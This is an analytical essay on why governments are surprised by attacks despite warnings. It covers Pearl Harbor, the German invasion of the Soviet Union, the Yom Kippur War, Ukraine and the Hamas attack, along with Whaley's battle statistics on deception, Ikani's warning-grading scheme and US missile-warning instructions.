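Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor, Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union and the Egyptian and Syrian attack on Israel in October 1973 each surprised a government that had evidence of what was coming. Historians attribute these surprises to noise, deception or the victim's assumptions. These causes are hard to separate, because a competent deceiver builds on what the victim already believes and hides false reports among the noise.

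### Pearl Harbor, December 1941

Wohlstetter's explanation starts with noise, in which her 1965 paper *Cuba and Pearl Harbor* (excerpted on the business blog SKMurphy, 2018) includes "signs pointing in the wrong direction". In late 1941 many of those signs were true. Japan was about to attack Malaya and the Philippines, so its naval movements to the south were signals of those attacks and noise to anyone worried about Hawaii. According to Copple, the war warning of 27 November referred to a "sudden aggressive move in any direction", and naval analysts in Hawaii expected an attack on Malaya.

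US Navy officers had already considered a Japanese attack on Hawaii. War games at the Naval War College had opened with Japanese carriers striking Pearl Harbor, and in December 1940 Rear Admiral Claude Bloch, who commanded naval forces in Hawaii, wrote to Navy leaders that Japan's first blow would probably be an air strike there. In his foreword to Wohlstetter's book on Pearl Harbor, Schelling blamed a tendency to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable. That explanation doesn't quite fit, since officers had rehearsed this attack and then left it out of their daily estimates. Northridge's *Pearl Harbor*, an article for CIA officers, considers the role of national stereotypes and wishful thinking.

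The two services also kept information from each other. The Navy did not tell Army intelligence in Hawaii that Japanese diplomats were burning their codes, which often means a country expects to close its embassies within days. Both services had orders to protect their sources by telling as few people as possible.

Japan added deception to this confusion. *Catching the Fox Unaware* (Hanyok, 2008) reconstructs the deception plan from captured documents, interviews with Japanese officers, and messages that the Americans intercepted in 1941 but decoded only after the war. The US Navy relied almost entirely on radio to locate the Japanese fleet, because Japan kept foreigners away from its dockyards and the Americans had too few aircraft to search for it. American codebreakers had recovered only about a tenth of the code groups in Japan's main naval code, mostly digits and stock phrases, so analysts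 identified a ship by its call sign, the direction of its signals, and the operator's "fist", his personal way of tapping out Morse code.

The Japanese planners falsified all of these. In the second week of November the aircraft carrier *Akagi* exchanged drill messages with Tokyo three times a day, which probably gave the deceivers a model to imitate later. Regular operators from the major ships then moved ashore to naval bases in Japan and kept transmitting under the old call signs while the fleet left for Hawaii. Other aircraft flew into the empty air bases to keep up the usual radio chatter. At sea, crews removed fuses from the transmitters or slipped paper between the contacts, and one communications officer put his transmitter key in a box and slept on it. The fleet received its orders by broadcasts that needed no reply.

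The American direction finders in the Philippines pointed correctly to a transmitter in Japan, but it was ashore rather than on the *Akagi*. The call sign, the operator's keying style and the bearing seemed to corroborate one another, yet a single operator produced all three. On 27 November the American station placed the *Akagi* near the base at Kure, although the fleet had been at sea for a day and was about a thousand miles away. The station took another bearing on the supposed *Akagi* on the morning of 7 December, and its report that the ship was south of Japan's main islands reached the American command as the first bombs fell.

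The Americans picked up at most a dozen of these false transmissions, but that was enough because they confirmed an old belief. Since 1927 American listeners had followed Japanese naval exercises in which the carriers waited in home waters for the US fleet to cross the Pacific. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto reversed that strategy in early 1941 and put all the carriers under one command. American intelligence came across the new command's name on 3 November but did not understand what it meant.

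Two of the intelligence officers in Hawaii, Joseph Rochefort and Edwin Layton, later denied that the radio deception had fooled them. Hanyok answers that they expressed no doubt about any of the intercepts or bearings in their 1941 reports. This is strong evidence that they accepted the false traffic, but the evidence that Japan needed it is weaker. In early December the false transmissions grew rarer, and the American summary for 2 December recorded a "complete blank of information on the carriers", yet the estimate of their location did not change. Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, said afterwards that there had been seven similar periods of uncertainty in six months. If analysts could take silence to mean that the carriers were at home, their estimate rested largely on assumption. The false traffic probably mattered most in late November, when a sudden silence after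 weeks of busy training might have attracted attention.

Japan also checked whether the plan was working. Listeners on Kwajalein Atoll and aboard the *Akagi* monitored American naval traffic and Honolulu's commercial radio stations for signs of alarm. Reese thought a deceiver needed this kind of feedback if the victim's behavior could not be predicted.

On the morning of the attack on Pearl Harbor, an Army officer dismissed a radar contact with the Japanese aircraft, a mistake that radio deception does not explain. According to the National Park Service's *Opana Mobile Radar Site*, two privates detected the first wave at 7:02, 137 miles north of Oahu, and one of them telephoned the information centre four minutes later. Kermit Tyler, an Army Air Corps lieutenant on his second turn of duty there, told them not to worry. The bombs began to fall at 7:50. The Roberts Commission's *Testimony of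 Lieutenant Kermit A. Tyler, Air Corps, United States Army* records Tyler saying that he had "very little" idea of his duties. The staff who plotted aircraft on the board had gone to breakfast at seven, and the controller was not there.

Nobody had told Tyler that American bombers were due. He guessed it after hearing a radio station on his way to work before dawn, and he also thought the aircraft might belong to the Navy, which kept its movements secret. His guess was reasonable, since friendly aircraft were common and he had never seen an enemy one on the board. The radar had worked as intended, detecting a large formation at long range, but nobody at the centre was responsible for telling friend from foe. Tyler also testified that no fighters were standing ready. A correct report might therefore have sent gunners to their posts, but it would have put few aircraft in the air.

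### The German invasion of the Soviet Union, June 1941

Joseph Stalin had far more warning than Kimmel. According to Stine's (1974) review of *Codeword Barbarossa*, the historian Barton Whaley listed 84 separate warnings that probably reached Soviet intelligence. Another count puts the number at 87. German forces still caught thousands of Soviet aircraft on the ground. Whaley rejected the view that Soviet intelligence was inept. He argued that Germany achieved surprise through a deliberate campaign to deceive Stalin, whereas Wohlstetter's Americans were confused by conflicting reports.

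The Germans first claimed that they were preparing to invade Britain. Adolf Hitler had given up that plan in September 1940, but his staff kept it alive as a cover story. *Stratagem* (Whaley, 1969) traces in detail how the cover story worked. A directive of 3 February 1941 ordered the army to hide its build-up in the east for as long as possible and then to explain it as training for the invasion of Britain. In April the army began faking invasion preparations along the coast from Scandinavia to Brittany. German intelligence passed false reports to the Russians. Hermann Göring, the head of the air force, told his commanders in France that the invasion of Britain was imminent, then privately admitted to two of them that he had lied.

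The propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, told his senior staff the same lie on 5 June. On 13 June he published an article hinting that Britain would be invaded within two months, then made a show of withdrawing the newspaper once foreign correspondents had copies. The world's press took this apparent censorship as proof that the article was true. Britain believed the story too, and its military chiefs kept holding back troops against an invasion into 1942, long after most of the German army had gone east.

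As the German army massed along the Soviet border, the claim that it was preparing to invade Britain became harder to believe. Rumours that Hitler would issue an ultimatum before any attack, demanding concessions from the Soviet Union, explained the build-up much better. According to an account on the military-history site Weapons and Warfare, Soviet intelligence files were full of reports that war was coming and reports that blackmail was coming, and if the blackmail was real, the war might never happen. Stalin doubted that his army could withstand the Germans, so he badly needed the ultimatum story to be true.

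The ultimatum story worked well because it made accurate intelligence seem to support a false conclusion. An army that gathers to extort concessions looks the same as one that gathers to invade, so reports of more divisions had a likelihood ratio close to 1. Dozens of such reports could accumulate without making Stalin more afraid of an immediate attack. The story also gave him a final indicator to wait for, an ultimatum that Germany never sent.

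Historians disagree about how far the Germans created this belief rather than only reinforcing it. Ziemke, in *Stalin Deceived*, describes the simulated invasion of Britain as offering Moscow and other governments an assortment of conclusions, which sounds closer to ambiguity than to a single convincing lie. In *What Stalin Knew*, a review of a book by the retired CIA officer David Murphy, Steury (2006) stresses Stalin's conviction that Hitler would attempt nothing in the east until he had dealt with Britain. In published Russian documents, Murphy found two letters in which Hitler assures Stalin that his troops have moved east to escape British bombing and gives his word of honour that he will not attack. Steury notes that some historians may doubt that the letters are genuine.

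Stalin's government also made its own intelligence worse. Ivan Proskurov, the head of military intelligence, had insisted on telling Stalin the truth. He was replaced, and a firing squad shot him in October 1941. His successor, Filipp Golikov, suppressed or altered reports that contradicted Stalin, and prospered. Stalin let German aircraft fly reconnaissance missions deep into Soviet territory because he feared that shooting at them would provoke a war. When Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt warned him, he suspected a plot to draw him into a war with Germany, and both did have something to gain from such a war. Steury concludes that Soviet intelligence served Stalin well and that he alone was responsible for ignoring it.

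Steury's verdict is hard to reconcile with Whaley's, but another case in *Stratagem* suggests how the two causes can combine. In the summer of 1940, when Hitler still meant to invade Britain across the Channel, the Germans planned a feint from Norway towards the east coast. British commanders had expected an eastern landing since early July, a month before the Germans began to suggest one, and they put more than fifteen divisions in the east and only five in the south. Whaley, who generally credits deception with a great deal, concedes that the British had started with their own mistake. The German feint may have strengthened it, though he does not prove even that. A historian who knew only the German plan and the British deployment would have concluded that the deception had worked.

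The German invasion surprised Stalin even though he knew that some of his intelligence was German disinformation. He could not tell which part, so he dismissed whatever he did not want to believe as disinformation.

### The Yom Kippur War, October 1973

In 1973, Israel's intelligence services relied on a set of assumptions they called "the Concept". They believed Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft able to strike deep inside Israel, and enough Scud missiles to deter Israel from striking deep inside Egypt. This was reasonable, because Egypt's leaders had wanted such weapons before they would fight, and good sources had told Israel so. But in late 1972 President Anwar Sadat decided to go to war without them. He planned to seize a strip of land across the Suez Canal, which his army could hold under the protection of its ground-based anti-aircraft missiles. Like the Americans in 1941,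 the Israelis were relying on a correct description of a plan the enemy had since changed.

Copple calls the Concept an informal checklist. As long as two items on it were missing, the Israelis gave little weight to other evidence. Egypt had been buying anti-aircraft and anti-tank missiles from the Soviet Union since the end of 1972, but those weapons were not on the list. The Israelis were reassured because Egypt lacked the aircraft that were on it, much as Stalin had been reassured because Germany had not issued an ultimatum.

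Egypt's deception suited this belief. Its yearly exercises near the canal had been conditioning Israeli analysts since the late 1960s. About a week before the war, Egypt announced that it was calling up four divisions of reservists for the exercise, and on 4 October it announced that it had released 20,000 of them. Four divisions contain many more than 20,000 men, so letting some go did little to weaken the attack. But the release seemed to be strong evidence of an exercise, and hard to fake, because an army that is about to attack does not normally send men home.

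American analysts had made a similar mistake five years earlier. *Deception*, a talk Davis and Grabo gave in April 1972, describes how the Soviet Union covered its preparations for invading Czechoslovakia by announcing a series of exercises. Many analysts believed the announcements because years of earlier ones had all been accurate. Those earlier announcements, made for ordinary reasons, had conditioned the analysts as well as a deliberate plan could have. Even after the invasion, some official reviews described the cover exercises as though they had taken place.

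An earlier alarm also made warnings in October 1973 less persuasive. That spring, Israel received reports that Egypt was about to attack. The chief of staff, David Elazar, raised the army's readiness and called up some reservists, at a cost of millions of dollars. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, had judged war unlikely, and no war came. The episode made another mobilisation harder to justify and increased Zeira's authority, but his assessment in October was wrong. Historians still disagree about whether Sadat intended to attack in the spring and postponed it, or was only testing and tiring the Israelis.

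Egypt needed to create only enough doubt to delay Israel's call-up of reserves, for which Israel counted on two days' notice. Much of the deception therefore aimed to create ambiguity rather than full belief in a false story. On 5 October, about a day before the attack, Israeli commanders saw more infantry and ammunition moving towards the canal and realised that this was no ordinary exercise. The deception still succeeded, because Israel no longer had the two days it had counted on.

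### Ukraine in 2022 and Israel in 2023

The American and British governments interpreted Russia's preparations correctly in the winter of 2021–22. Besides the field hospitals, Copple cites Russia's public claims on Ukrainian territory and the movement of forces from its central and western military districts. Russia also tried a ruse that closely resembled Egypt's release of reservists. On 15 February 2022, nine days before the invasion, its defence ministry announced that some units had finished their exercises and were going home, and released film of tanks leaving on trains. This did not deceive American officials, who replied that Russia had added thousands of troops. They could check the announcement within a day or two because they had satellite images and other sources that Russia could not control.

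Germany and France had access to much of the same evidence and still did not expect a full invasion. General Thierry Burkhard, France's chief of defence staff, said in March 2022 that French intelligence services had thought conquering Ukraine would come at a monstrous cost to Russia, and that Russia had other options. They were right about the cost but wrongly assumed that Vladimir Putin had made the same calculation. The allies disagreed about what Putin would do with his troops, not where the troops were, so more photographs of them would not have settled the dispute.

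More than a year before Hamas attacked on 7 October 2023, Israeli intelligence had obtained a Hamas plan, which it called Jericho Wall, for breaking through the barrier around Gaza. Copple reports that officials dismissed it as "aspirational" and "totally imaginative". They thought Hamas could not carry it out and would not risk Israel's response. The *New York Times*, which revealed the plan in November 2023, reported that an analyst in Unit 8200, the army's signals-intelligence unit, had warned in July that a day-long Hamas exercise closely matched it. A colonel responsible for Gaza set her warning aside.

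A plan is weaker evidence than it seems in retrospect, because armed groups and general staffs write many plans they never carry out. It shows what an enemy would like to do, but not whether or when he will do it. An exercise that follows the plan step by step is much stronger evidence, because it shows that the enemy is putting time and effort into the plan. Dismissing the warning of July 2023 is therefore harder to excuse than the original dismissal of the plan. Hamas had also stayed out of two recent rounds of fighting between Israel and another armed group in Gaza. Whether or not Hamas meant to deceive the Israelis, this encouraged them to think that it wanted quiet.

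In both cases, people judged an attack unlikely because they thought the attacker would lose more than it gained. The American officials who predicted the invasion of Ukraine considered it no more sensible than the French did, but they had better evidence that Putin had decided to invade, and they gave that evidence more weight than their own view of his interests.

### The dispute over causes

Wohlstetter thought the difficulty lay in the evidence itself. Even honest and capable analysts will fail to pick out the true signals in time, particularly if they are looking for the wrong ones. Whaley thought she had overlooked deception by the enemy. If the enemy is deliberately producing false signals, sorting the evidence better may only lead the victim to the wrong conclusion sooner.

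Other scholars attribute surprise mainly to how analysts and leaders think. Richard Betts argued in a 1978 article, *Analysis, War, and Decision*, that intelligence failures are inevitable, and that leaders make the most important mistakes more often than the people who collect or analyse intelligence. He doubted that reorganisation would help much, because a more sensitive warning system gives more false alarms, and people soon treat an official assigned to argue against the majority as a ritual and ignore them. Israel's experience supports him. After 1973 an official commission recommended that its intelligence services make more room for dissent, but fifty years later they disregarded an analyst who disagreed with the prevailing view.

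Michael Handel, who wrote about the 1973 war, described a paradox of risk: the riskier an attack appears, the less the victim expects it, and so the less risky it becomes. The paradox fits Japan's voyage across the Pacific, Egypt's crossing of the canal against a stronger army, and the Hamas attack. It also makes it harder to estimate the base rate of an attack from how foolish it would be, because a clever enemy will prefer an attack that looks foolish.

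Ephraim Kam examined eleven surprise attacks in *Surprise Attack* (1988) and, like Grabo, emphasised how slowly people change their minds. Evidence of an attack usually arrives in small pieces, so analysts can explain away each one without ever considering them all together. On Kam's account, an enemy can achieve surprise without deceiving anyone. The American estimate in early December 1941, which placed radio-silent Japanese carriers in home waters, fits this account well.

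Ariel Levite objected that these explanations blame analysts for misreading warnings they never had. In *Intelligence and Strategic Surprises* (1987) he compared Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway six months later. American codebreakers learned where and roughly when the Japanese would attack Midway, and the admirals acted on it. Nobody had such exact warning of Pearl Harbor. Hanyok's evidence supports Levite, because the navy had a collection problem if it could read only a tenth of the enemy's code groups and had no other source. But the admirals at Midway were already at war and did not need convincing that Japan would attack, so the comparison gives them too much credit. Levite's argument also does not explain why Stalin was surprised, since he had many precise warnings.

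Erik Dahl's *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013) compared intelligence failures with successes, including foiled terrorist plots. He concluded that preventing an attack requires precise warning and leaders willing to listen. He argued that general warnings are fairly common but rarely lead anyone to act. The attacks of 11 September 2001 fit this well. Jack Davis, writing for the CIA's Sherman Kent Center in 2003, found that intelligence officials had warned clearly and often that a major al-Qaeda attack inside the United States was increasingly likely. Many of the officials responsible for acting on the warning believed it, but they did not take measures that matched the threat because these were costly and disruptive. Davis reports that some observers call this "inconvenient warning".

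Scholars sometimes disagree because they are considering different stages of the same failure. Copple cites work by Borer, Twining and Burkett that includes Korea among the cases where intelligence gave clear warning and the president failed to recognise it, but Grabo holds that analysts did not expect the North Korean invasion of June 1950. There were two surprises in Korea that year, the invasion and the Chinese offensive in November, and the label "the Korean War" can leave unclear which one is meant.

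The theories conflict over what a government should do. If Levite is right, it should spend money on codebreakers and agents. If Betts is right, extra spending on them will not prevent the next failure, and the government should arrange its forces to survive one. Whaley's argument implies that it should favour sources the enemy does not know about or cannot imitate. The cases partly support each theory. Better codebreaking would probably have helped Kimmel, but Stalin already had better intelligence than he was willing to use. A defence that did not depend on two days' notice would have helped Israel in 1973 whatever its analysts believed.

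### Hindsight and the choice of cases

All these accounts come from people who knew the outcome. Wohlstetter compared them to a reader who turns to the last page of a detective story and then easily picks out the clues. She observed that people forget the noise first, so the signals later seem much clearer than they were. The historian's method can make this worse. Whaley's list of 84 warnings does not show how many reports at the time pointed to an ultimatum, an invasion of Britain or nothing at all. Without that information, nobody can work out how much weight Stalin should have given the 84 warnings.

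Some of the warnings were probably not warnings. Steury criticises Murphy for too readily accepting that everything that seemed to point to an invasion did. German troop movements in July 1940 may have had nothing to do with it, and neither may Hitler's visit in May 1941 to East Prussia and the port of Gotenhafen, where he inspected two battleships. Steury agrees with Murphy's main conclusion, and the surprise is still remarkable if many of the 84 warnings are discarded, but the count depends on knowing that the invasion took place.

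Famous cases are also a biased sample, because historians write books about disasters and seldom about autumn exercises that were not cover for an attack. This bias weakens any explanation drawn from disasters alone. For example, analysts held strong assumptions before Pearl Harbor, but they also hold strong assumptions in years when nothing happens and the assumptions are correct. Zeira's judgment that Egypt would not attack had been right in the spring of 1973. Showing that such beliefs cause surprise would require knowing how often they lead analysts to the right answer.

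Successful warnings are especially easy to miss in the historical record. If a government mobilises in time and the enemy calls off the attack, the record contains a mobilisation and no war, just as it would after a false alarm. Israel's alert in the spring of 1973 may have been an expensive mistake, or it may have delayed a war by five months. Unless Egyptian documents settle what Sadat intended, the alert can be used as evidence for either ignoring or heeding the next warning.

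A single case can still establish that something is possible. Pearl Harbor shows that accurate instruments can place a fleet in the wrong location if the enemy controls the signals they receive. The German invasion of the Soviet Union shows that a leader can receive dozens of true reports without becoming more alarmed, because he already believes an explanation that accounts for them all. Neither case shows how often such deceptions fail, because attackers have little reason to publicise a ruse that nobody believed, and defenders cannot report one they never noticed.

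## Counts of deception and surprise across many battles

Whaley tried to find out how often deception works by counting cases, including those where it failed. He studied battles one at a time in published sources and recorded whether the attacker had used deception and whether the attack surprised the defender. His first count covered 168 battles in 17 wars from 1914 to 1968, and the list later grew to 232 engagements and extended to 1973. In April 1980, analysts working for the CIA used the longer list to test several maxims about deception. In their tables, attackers achieved surprise in about 93 per cent of the engagements where they used deception and in about a third of those where they did not.

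### The first count

Whaley's early results were presented at a Pentagon seminar in April 1972, and the printed version of Davis and Grabo's talk at the same seminar opens with a summary of them. In 50 battles that began with intense surprise, the attackers far exceeded their objectives 17 times and lost once. In 50 battles without initial surprise, attackers lost 30 and far exceeded their objectives once. Attackers who achieved surprise inflicted an average of 15 casualties for each one they suffered, compared with 1.7 for those who did not.

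Secrecy alone accounted for only 4 of 61 strategic surprises and at most 7 of 54 tactical ones, while deception was a main or significant cause of 82 per cent of the strategic surprises and 57 per cent of the tactical ones. To explain why deception mattered more in strategic surprise, Whaley starts from Clausewitz's view that surprise is much easier in tactics than in strategy. A large operation is slow and visible, and too many people know about it, so the defender will almost certainly detect something. The attacker's best hope is then to supply a wrong explanation for it.

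"Strategic" here refers to the scale of the operation, and most of the battles took place in wars already under way. Davis and Grabo list five things an attacker may conceal: the intention to attack, and the attack's time, place, strength and style. Warning officers care most about the intention. A defender already at war knows the enemy intends to attack, so the percentages mostly describe deception about when, where and how. They are weaker evidence about a government at peace that has to decide whether war is coming.

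The figures were still well received. Another speaker at the seminar quoted a Princeton football coach who thought an ounce of deception was worth a 240-pound tackle. Davis and Grabo reported that some warning officers wanted to make Whaley's manuscript required reading, at a time when the Pentagon Library's card catalogue had no entry under "Warning" or "Deception".

Whaley told planners that deception made surprise eight times as likely. In the CIA tables, surprise was about three times as likely with deception as without it, and other factors may well explain part of that difference. The same able commanders appear on the list repeatedly, and an able commander who uses deception is probably also fast and good at keeping secrets. Whaley himself says Rommel's drives across North Africa achieved a succession of surprises, which apparently relied on no deception beyond feints. Rommel moved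 quickly and threatened several objectives at once.

### Magruder's principle

One maxim the CIA's analysts tested was Magruder's principle, which holds that it is easier to strengthen a belief the victim already has than to persuade him of a new one. The Allies followed it in 1944. They knew from decoded German messages that Hitler expected the invasion at Calais, and they built their deception on that expectation. Whaley similarly theorized that the best deception makes the false explanation plausible, and the true one implausible, in light of the victim's own experience.

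In the CIA's tables, deceptions based on what the victim already believed succeeded in 106 of 110 cases, or 96 per cent. The others succeeded in 17 of 21, or 81 per cent. If these battles had been chosen at random, chance alone would produce a gap this large in this direction only about 2 per cent of the time. But each group had only four failures. If a second researcher had classified two of the smaller group's failures as based on the victim's beliefs, the rates would have been 95 and 89 per cent, a difference too small to mean much.

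Such decisions are also easily biased. A historian who knows that a general fell for a story will look for signs that he was inclined to believe it, and will usually find some. The principle is probably sound, since psychologists have other evidence that people see what they expect. But deceptions that did not exploit an existing belief still worked about four times in five. This less noticed figure may matter more to a defender, because it means an open mind gave the victims on this list little protection.

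### Earlier false alerts

The CIA's analysts also asked whether defenders who had already had false alerts were easier to surprise. Defenders were surprised in 92 per cent of the engagements with earlier false alerts and in 67 per cent of the rest. This difference, which on its own would suggest a strong cry-wolf effect, changes when the engagements are divided by whether the attacker also used deception. The cells below cover 224 of the 232 engagements.

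| Surprise followed in | Earlier false alerts | No earlier false alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Engagements with deception | 23 of 23 (100%) | 106 of 115 (92%) |
| Engagements without deception | 1 of 3 (33%) | 26 of 83 (31%) |
| All engagements | 24 of 26 (92%) | 132 of 198 (67%) |

Attackers used deception in 23 of the 26 engagements with false alerts (88 per cent) but in only 115 of the other 198 (58 per cent). Deception is associated with surprise whether or not there have been false alerts, so the engagements with false alerts would have had more surprises anyway. If false alerts made no difference, the 23 engagements with deception would have produced surprise 92 per cent of the time and the other three 31 per cent of the time, as in the right-hand column. That would give about 22 surprises in 26 engagements, or 85 per cent, compared with the actual 24, or 92 per cent. Deception therefore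 accounts for roughly seven-tenths of the gap between the 67 per cent surprise rate without false alerts and the 92 per cent rate with them. The rest of the gap amounts to two engagements.

Nine of the 138 deceptions on the list failed to produce surprise, and all nine were among the 115 without false alerts. The lack of failures among the 23 with false alerts could easily be luck, because 23 deceptions picked at random from the list would have an 18 per cent chance of including none of the nine.

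False alerts were rarely a planned part of the deceptions on the list. A likelier reason why the two go together is that a long preparation gives the attacker time to work out a deception and the defender more occasions to raise the alarm. If an attacker does cause false alerts on purpose, as in conditioning, the alerts and the deception are the same thing, and separating them would hide a real effect.

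None of this is evidence against the cry-wolf effect, because the effect would have been hard to detect in this list. When attackers used deception, surprise was already so common that false alerts could have raised its rate by at most eight percentage points. Only three of the engagements without deception involved false alerts. Experiments in which researchers control the number of false alarms are a much better test.

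### How the battles got onto the list

The CIA's analysts warned that they had a convenience sample, meaning cases collected because the information was readily available. The percentages may not hold for battles in general. Whaley also said his sampling allowed only an "impressionistic" statement of how common different kinds of plan were.

A more specific worry is how he found deceptions. In the introduction to the 2007 reprint of *Stratagem*, he says that about halfway through the research he adopted a rule: whenever a source reported surprise, he looked closely for even faint hints of deception. This was a sensible way to find deceptions, since only six had come to him already labelled as such. But if he searched less hard where nobody was surprised, he would have missed more of the deceptions that failed, and the success rate would be too high.

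The table allows a rough check of how much overlooked deception could matter. It lists 68 engagements without surprise and records deception in nine of them. If he overlooked deception in another 20, the rate of surprise would fall from 93 to 82 per cent with deception and rise from 31 to 41 per cent without it. For the difference to vanish, he would have had to overlook deception in about 47 of the 59 remaining cases, which is hard to believe. Deception and surprise are therefore probably linked, but the 93 per cent figure is not very reliable.

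The casualty figures have a similar flaw. Whaley also treated very lopsided casualties as a clue that there had been surprise or deception. To the extent that he found surprises this way, his result that surprise leads to lopsided casualties is circular.

In *Military Deception in Focus*, Skeffington avoided a convenience sample by drawing 40 battles at random from history. He found deception in 30 to 53 per cent of operations, whereas earlier estimates were above 80 per cent. If those estimates go back to Whaley's 82 per cent, the comparison is unfair to him, because his figure was the share of strategic surprises that involved deception, not the share of all operations. The proper comparison is with the CIA's version of the list, where 138 of 224 engagements, or 62 per cent, involved deception.

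That is still somewhat higher than Skeffington's range. Forty battles is a small sample, and if the true share were 45 per cent, samples of that size would commonly give shares from 30 to 60 per cent. Whaley's impression of war as a whole is closer to Skeffington's result than to the share in his own list. He wrote that most battles since 1914 had been planned with a single objective, which leaves a deceiver with no plausible alternative to offer. His list probably contains too many of the clever operations that historians like to write about.

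Even a perfect sample would include only deceptions already used. Davis and Grabo worried most about measures the Soviet Union was probably holding in reserve for when its survival was at stake. They were "only slightly consoled" by Whaley's conclusion that Soviet deception was relatively unsophisticated next to that of Britain or Israel. They had reason to be cautious, since Axelrod's model also predicts that the best deceptions will be missing from the record until the stakes are very high.

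### Why a list of battles has no false-alarm rate

The list contains only battles that took place. A researcher can use it to estimate how often attacks came as a surprise, which is close to a miss rate. Estimating a false-alarm rate, the proportion of peaceful periods in which someone gave a warning, would require records of those periods too.

In each of the 26 engagements with "false alerts", a real attack eventually followed the alert, so these cases do not fill this gap. The list records only battles, so it would omit a government that mobilised ten times against a neighbour who never attacked. It also omits bluffs. It therefore cannot show how likely an attack is after an alert, which is what a government wants to know when it receives one.

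The same gap affects any indicator drawn from past battles. The histories may show how often manoeuvres came before an attack, but not how often they occur in peaceful months, so they cannot supply a likelihood ratio. Battle records alone would also make a policy of mobilising every month look successful, because they would show that the country was never caught unprepared but leave out the months when it mobilised and no attack came.

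To measure false alarms, researchers would have to choose months or crises at random and record every warning in them, whether or not an attack came. This would be tedious because nearly all the months would be quiet and governments keep many alerts secret.

### Grading a warning by its stages

The list also classifies every outcome as either surprise or no surprise, as most writing on the subject does. Ikani proposes grading a warning separately on whether analysts understood the threat accurately and in time (analytical), whether the warning reached the right people (process), and whether those people took it seriously (political). Rejecting a warning on its merits still counts as taking it seriously. Each dimension has five grades: full success, near success, moderate success or failure, significant failure, and complete failure.

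Ikani rates the American warning of Russia's 2022 invasion a full success, even though the attack went ahead, because the Biden administration received it in good time, understood it and accepted it. French officials were harder to convince, partly because they remembered the false American intelligence about Iraq two decades earlier.

Ikani then grades three other cases, using 23 public records:

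| Case | Analysis | Process | Political response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 in Britain | Significant failure | Complete failure | Significant failure |
| Russian interference in the 2016 US election | Full success | Significant failure | Moderate |
| The EU before Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 | Moderate | Near success | Significant failure |

The American case is the best argument for the scheme. Dutch intelligence had broken into the network of a Russian hacking group in 2014, and American agencies knew by the summer of 2015 that the group was inside the Democratic National Committee's computers. In September an FBI agent telephoned the committee and asked for its cybersecurity team, but it had none, so the operator transferred him to the general help desk. The employee who later took his call doubted that he was from the FBI. The committee began to cooperate fully only in June 2016,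 a month before WikiLeaks published 20,000 of its emails. The problem was getting the warning through by telephone, but labeling the case simply an intelligence failure might have led to spending on better collection instead.

Before the annexation of Crimea, the Polish and Swedish foreign ministers repeatedly warned their EU colleagues, who dismissed them as hawks on Russia. Ikani partly blames the cry-wolf effect, but several of the reluctant governments had close ties to Russia's energy sector. One case is not enough to separate the two explanations, just as Whaley's list is not enough to separate false alerts from deception.

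The grades are matters of judgment. Two careful readers of the same file could disagree about whether a delay was "minor", which is compatible with near success, or "noticeable", which is not. The scheme still seems an improvement, because they would at least be disagreeing about a particular stage.

It does not solve the problem of false alarms, since all three threats were real. Ikani quotes Mary McCarthy, who wrote of the American warning system in 1994 that "most successful warnings appear to be false alarms", because they give a government time to prevent or deter the attack. Israel's alert in spring 1973 may have been such a warning. It could be graded on process and political response but not on analysis.

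## Official documents on missile-warning systems

Official instructions tell missile-warning staff what to do with a report before anyone knows whether it is true, and which mistakes will count against them. US Strategic Command issued one such document, the 111-page instruction SI 534-16, in September 2011. It covers missile warning and the detection of nuclear explosions. The command released a redacted copy in November 2018 to the Nautilus Institute, a security research group. Hayes, the institute's director, warns that later orders may have replaced it. At least part of it is out of date. The warning centre belonged to Strategic Command in 2011, but Space Operations Command's *Space Warning Squadrons* (2022), a directive to the units that run the sensors, describes the centres that receive their data as belonging to US Space Command.

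### From a burst of heat to a report

The instruction divides warning into three roles. Detection means picking out a launch from glare and other background. Discrimination means using features such as direction and location to identify which launches threaten American interests. Notification means sending the results to command centres by computer or by voice.

Much of the work is telling threats from harmless launches, because most launches are harmless to the United States. Hayes cites six to twenty missiles on an uneventful shift at Buckley, the Colorado base that controls the infrared satellites. A launch counts as a threat if it could endanger North America, the sea within 100 nautical miles of its coast, Hawaii, or American forces, allies or national interests. Launches that the United States or Canada planned in advance have their own categories, so advance notice helps staff classify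 some launches, but without it they must judge a rocket by its flight.

People in each role can adjust their own rate of anomalous reports. Operators who accept fainter flashes will catch smaller missiles but also more glare. Staff who allow a wide margin for where a missile might land will count more harmless flights as threats, and those who send reports sooner have less time to check them. No setting short of reporting nothing brings the rate to zero, because some glare looks more like a launch than some launches do.

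### Two thresholds and one set of satellites

Strategic Command sets different thresholds for warning of missiles aimed at troops overseas (theatre warning) and missiles aimed at North America (strategic warning). Because short-range missiles arrive within minutes, theatre commanders have adopted a policy of "assured" warning, which favours fast reports over unambiguous ones and accepts "the increased likelihood of false event reports". Strategic warning, by contrast, must be "timely, accurate, continuous, unambiguous".

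The thresholds differ because people use the warnings differently. Theatre warning gives troops a chance to leave buildings or intercept the missile, according to a fact sheet from U.S. Strategic Command. A false theatre warning wastes a few minutes and perhaps an interceptor, whereas a false strategic warning could contribute to a nuclear launch.

Theatre and strategic warning nevertheless start with the same infrared satellites. In 2011 the control station at Buckley processed their data for both, then sent theatre reports over one network and strategic reports over another. Army ground stations in Germany, Qatar, South Korea and Japan could also receive data directly from some satellites. Hayes points out that a fault or an intrusion in the shared equipment could affect both at once.

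Staff can also put a missile in the wrong class, which the instruction calls "event mistyping". Correct typing is critical because it "prompts certain actions at the operational and strategic levels". Hayes fears that a centralised system could pass on and amplify a regional mistake within minutes, whereas the loosely linked regional commands of the 1980s would have damped it. The instruction shows that the two systems are connected, but not how often a mistaken theatre report has reached the strategic level. Any report of an attack on North America still has to go through NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that assesses such attacks.

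### Releasing a report and counting the mistakes

SI 534-16 contains detailed rules for the units that issue theatre warnings. Many of these rules repeat those in U.S. Strategic Command's *Theater Event Systems (TES) Architecture and Operations* (2004), an earlier directive that is also heavily redacted.

Under one rule, a region gets the top rating, green, only if it has complete stereo coverage, meaning that two satellites watch the same area from different angles. Two satellites can locate a heat source, whereas one can determine only its direction. A reflection is also less likely to cause a false detection by both, because it is bright only from certain directions. The rating measures readiness and is not a condition for sending a report, so a report can presumably still cover an area that only one satellite can see. Stereo coverage does not provide dual phenomenology, because both satellites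 detect heat.

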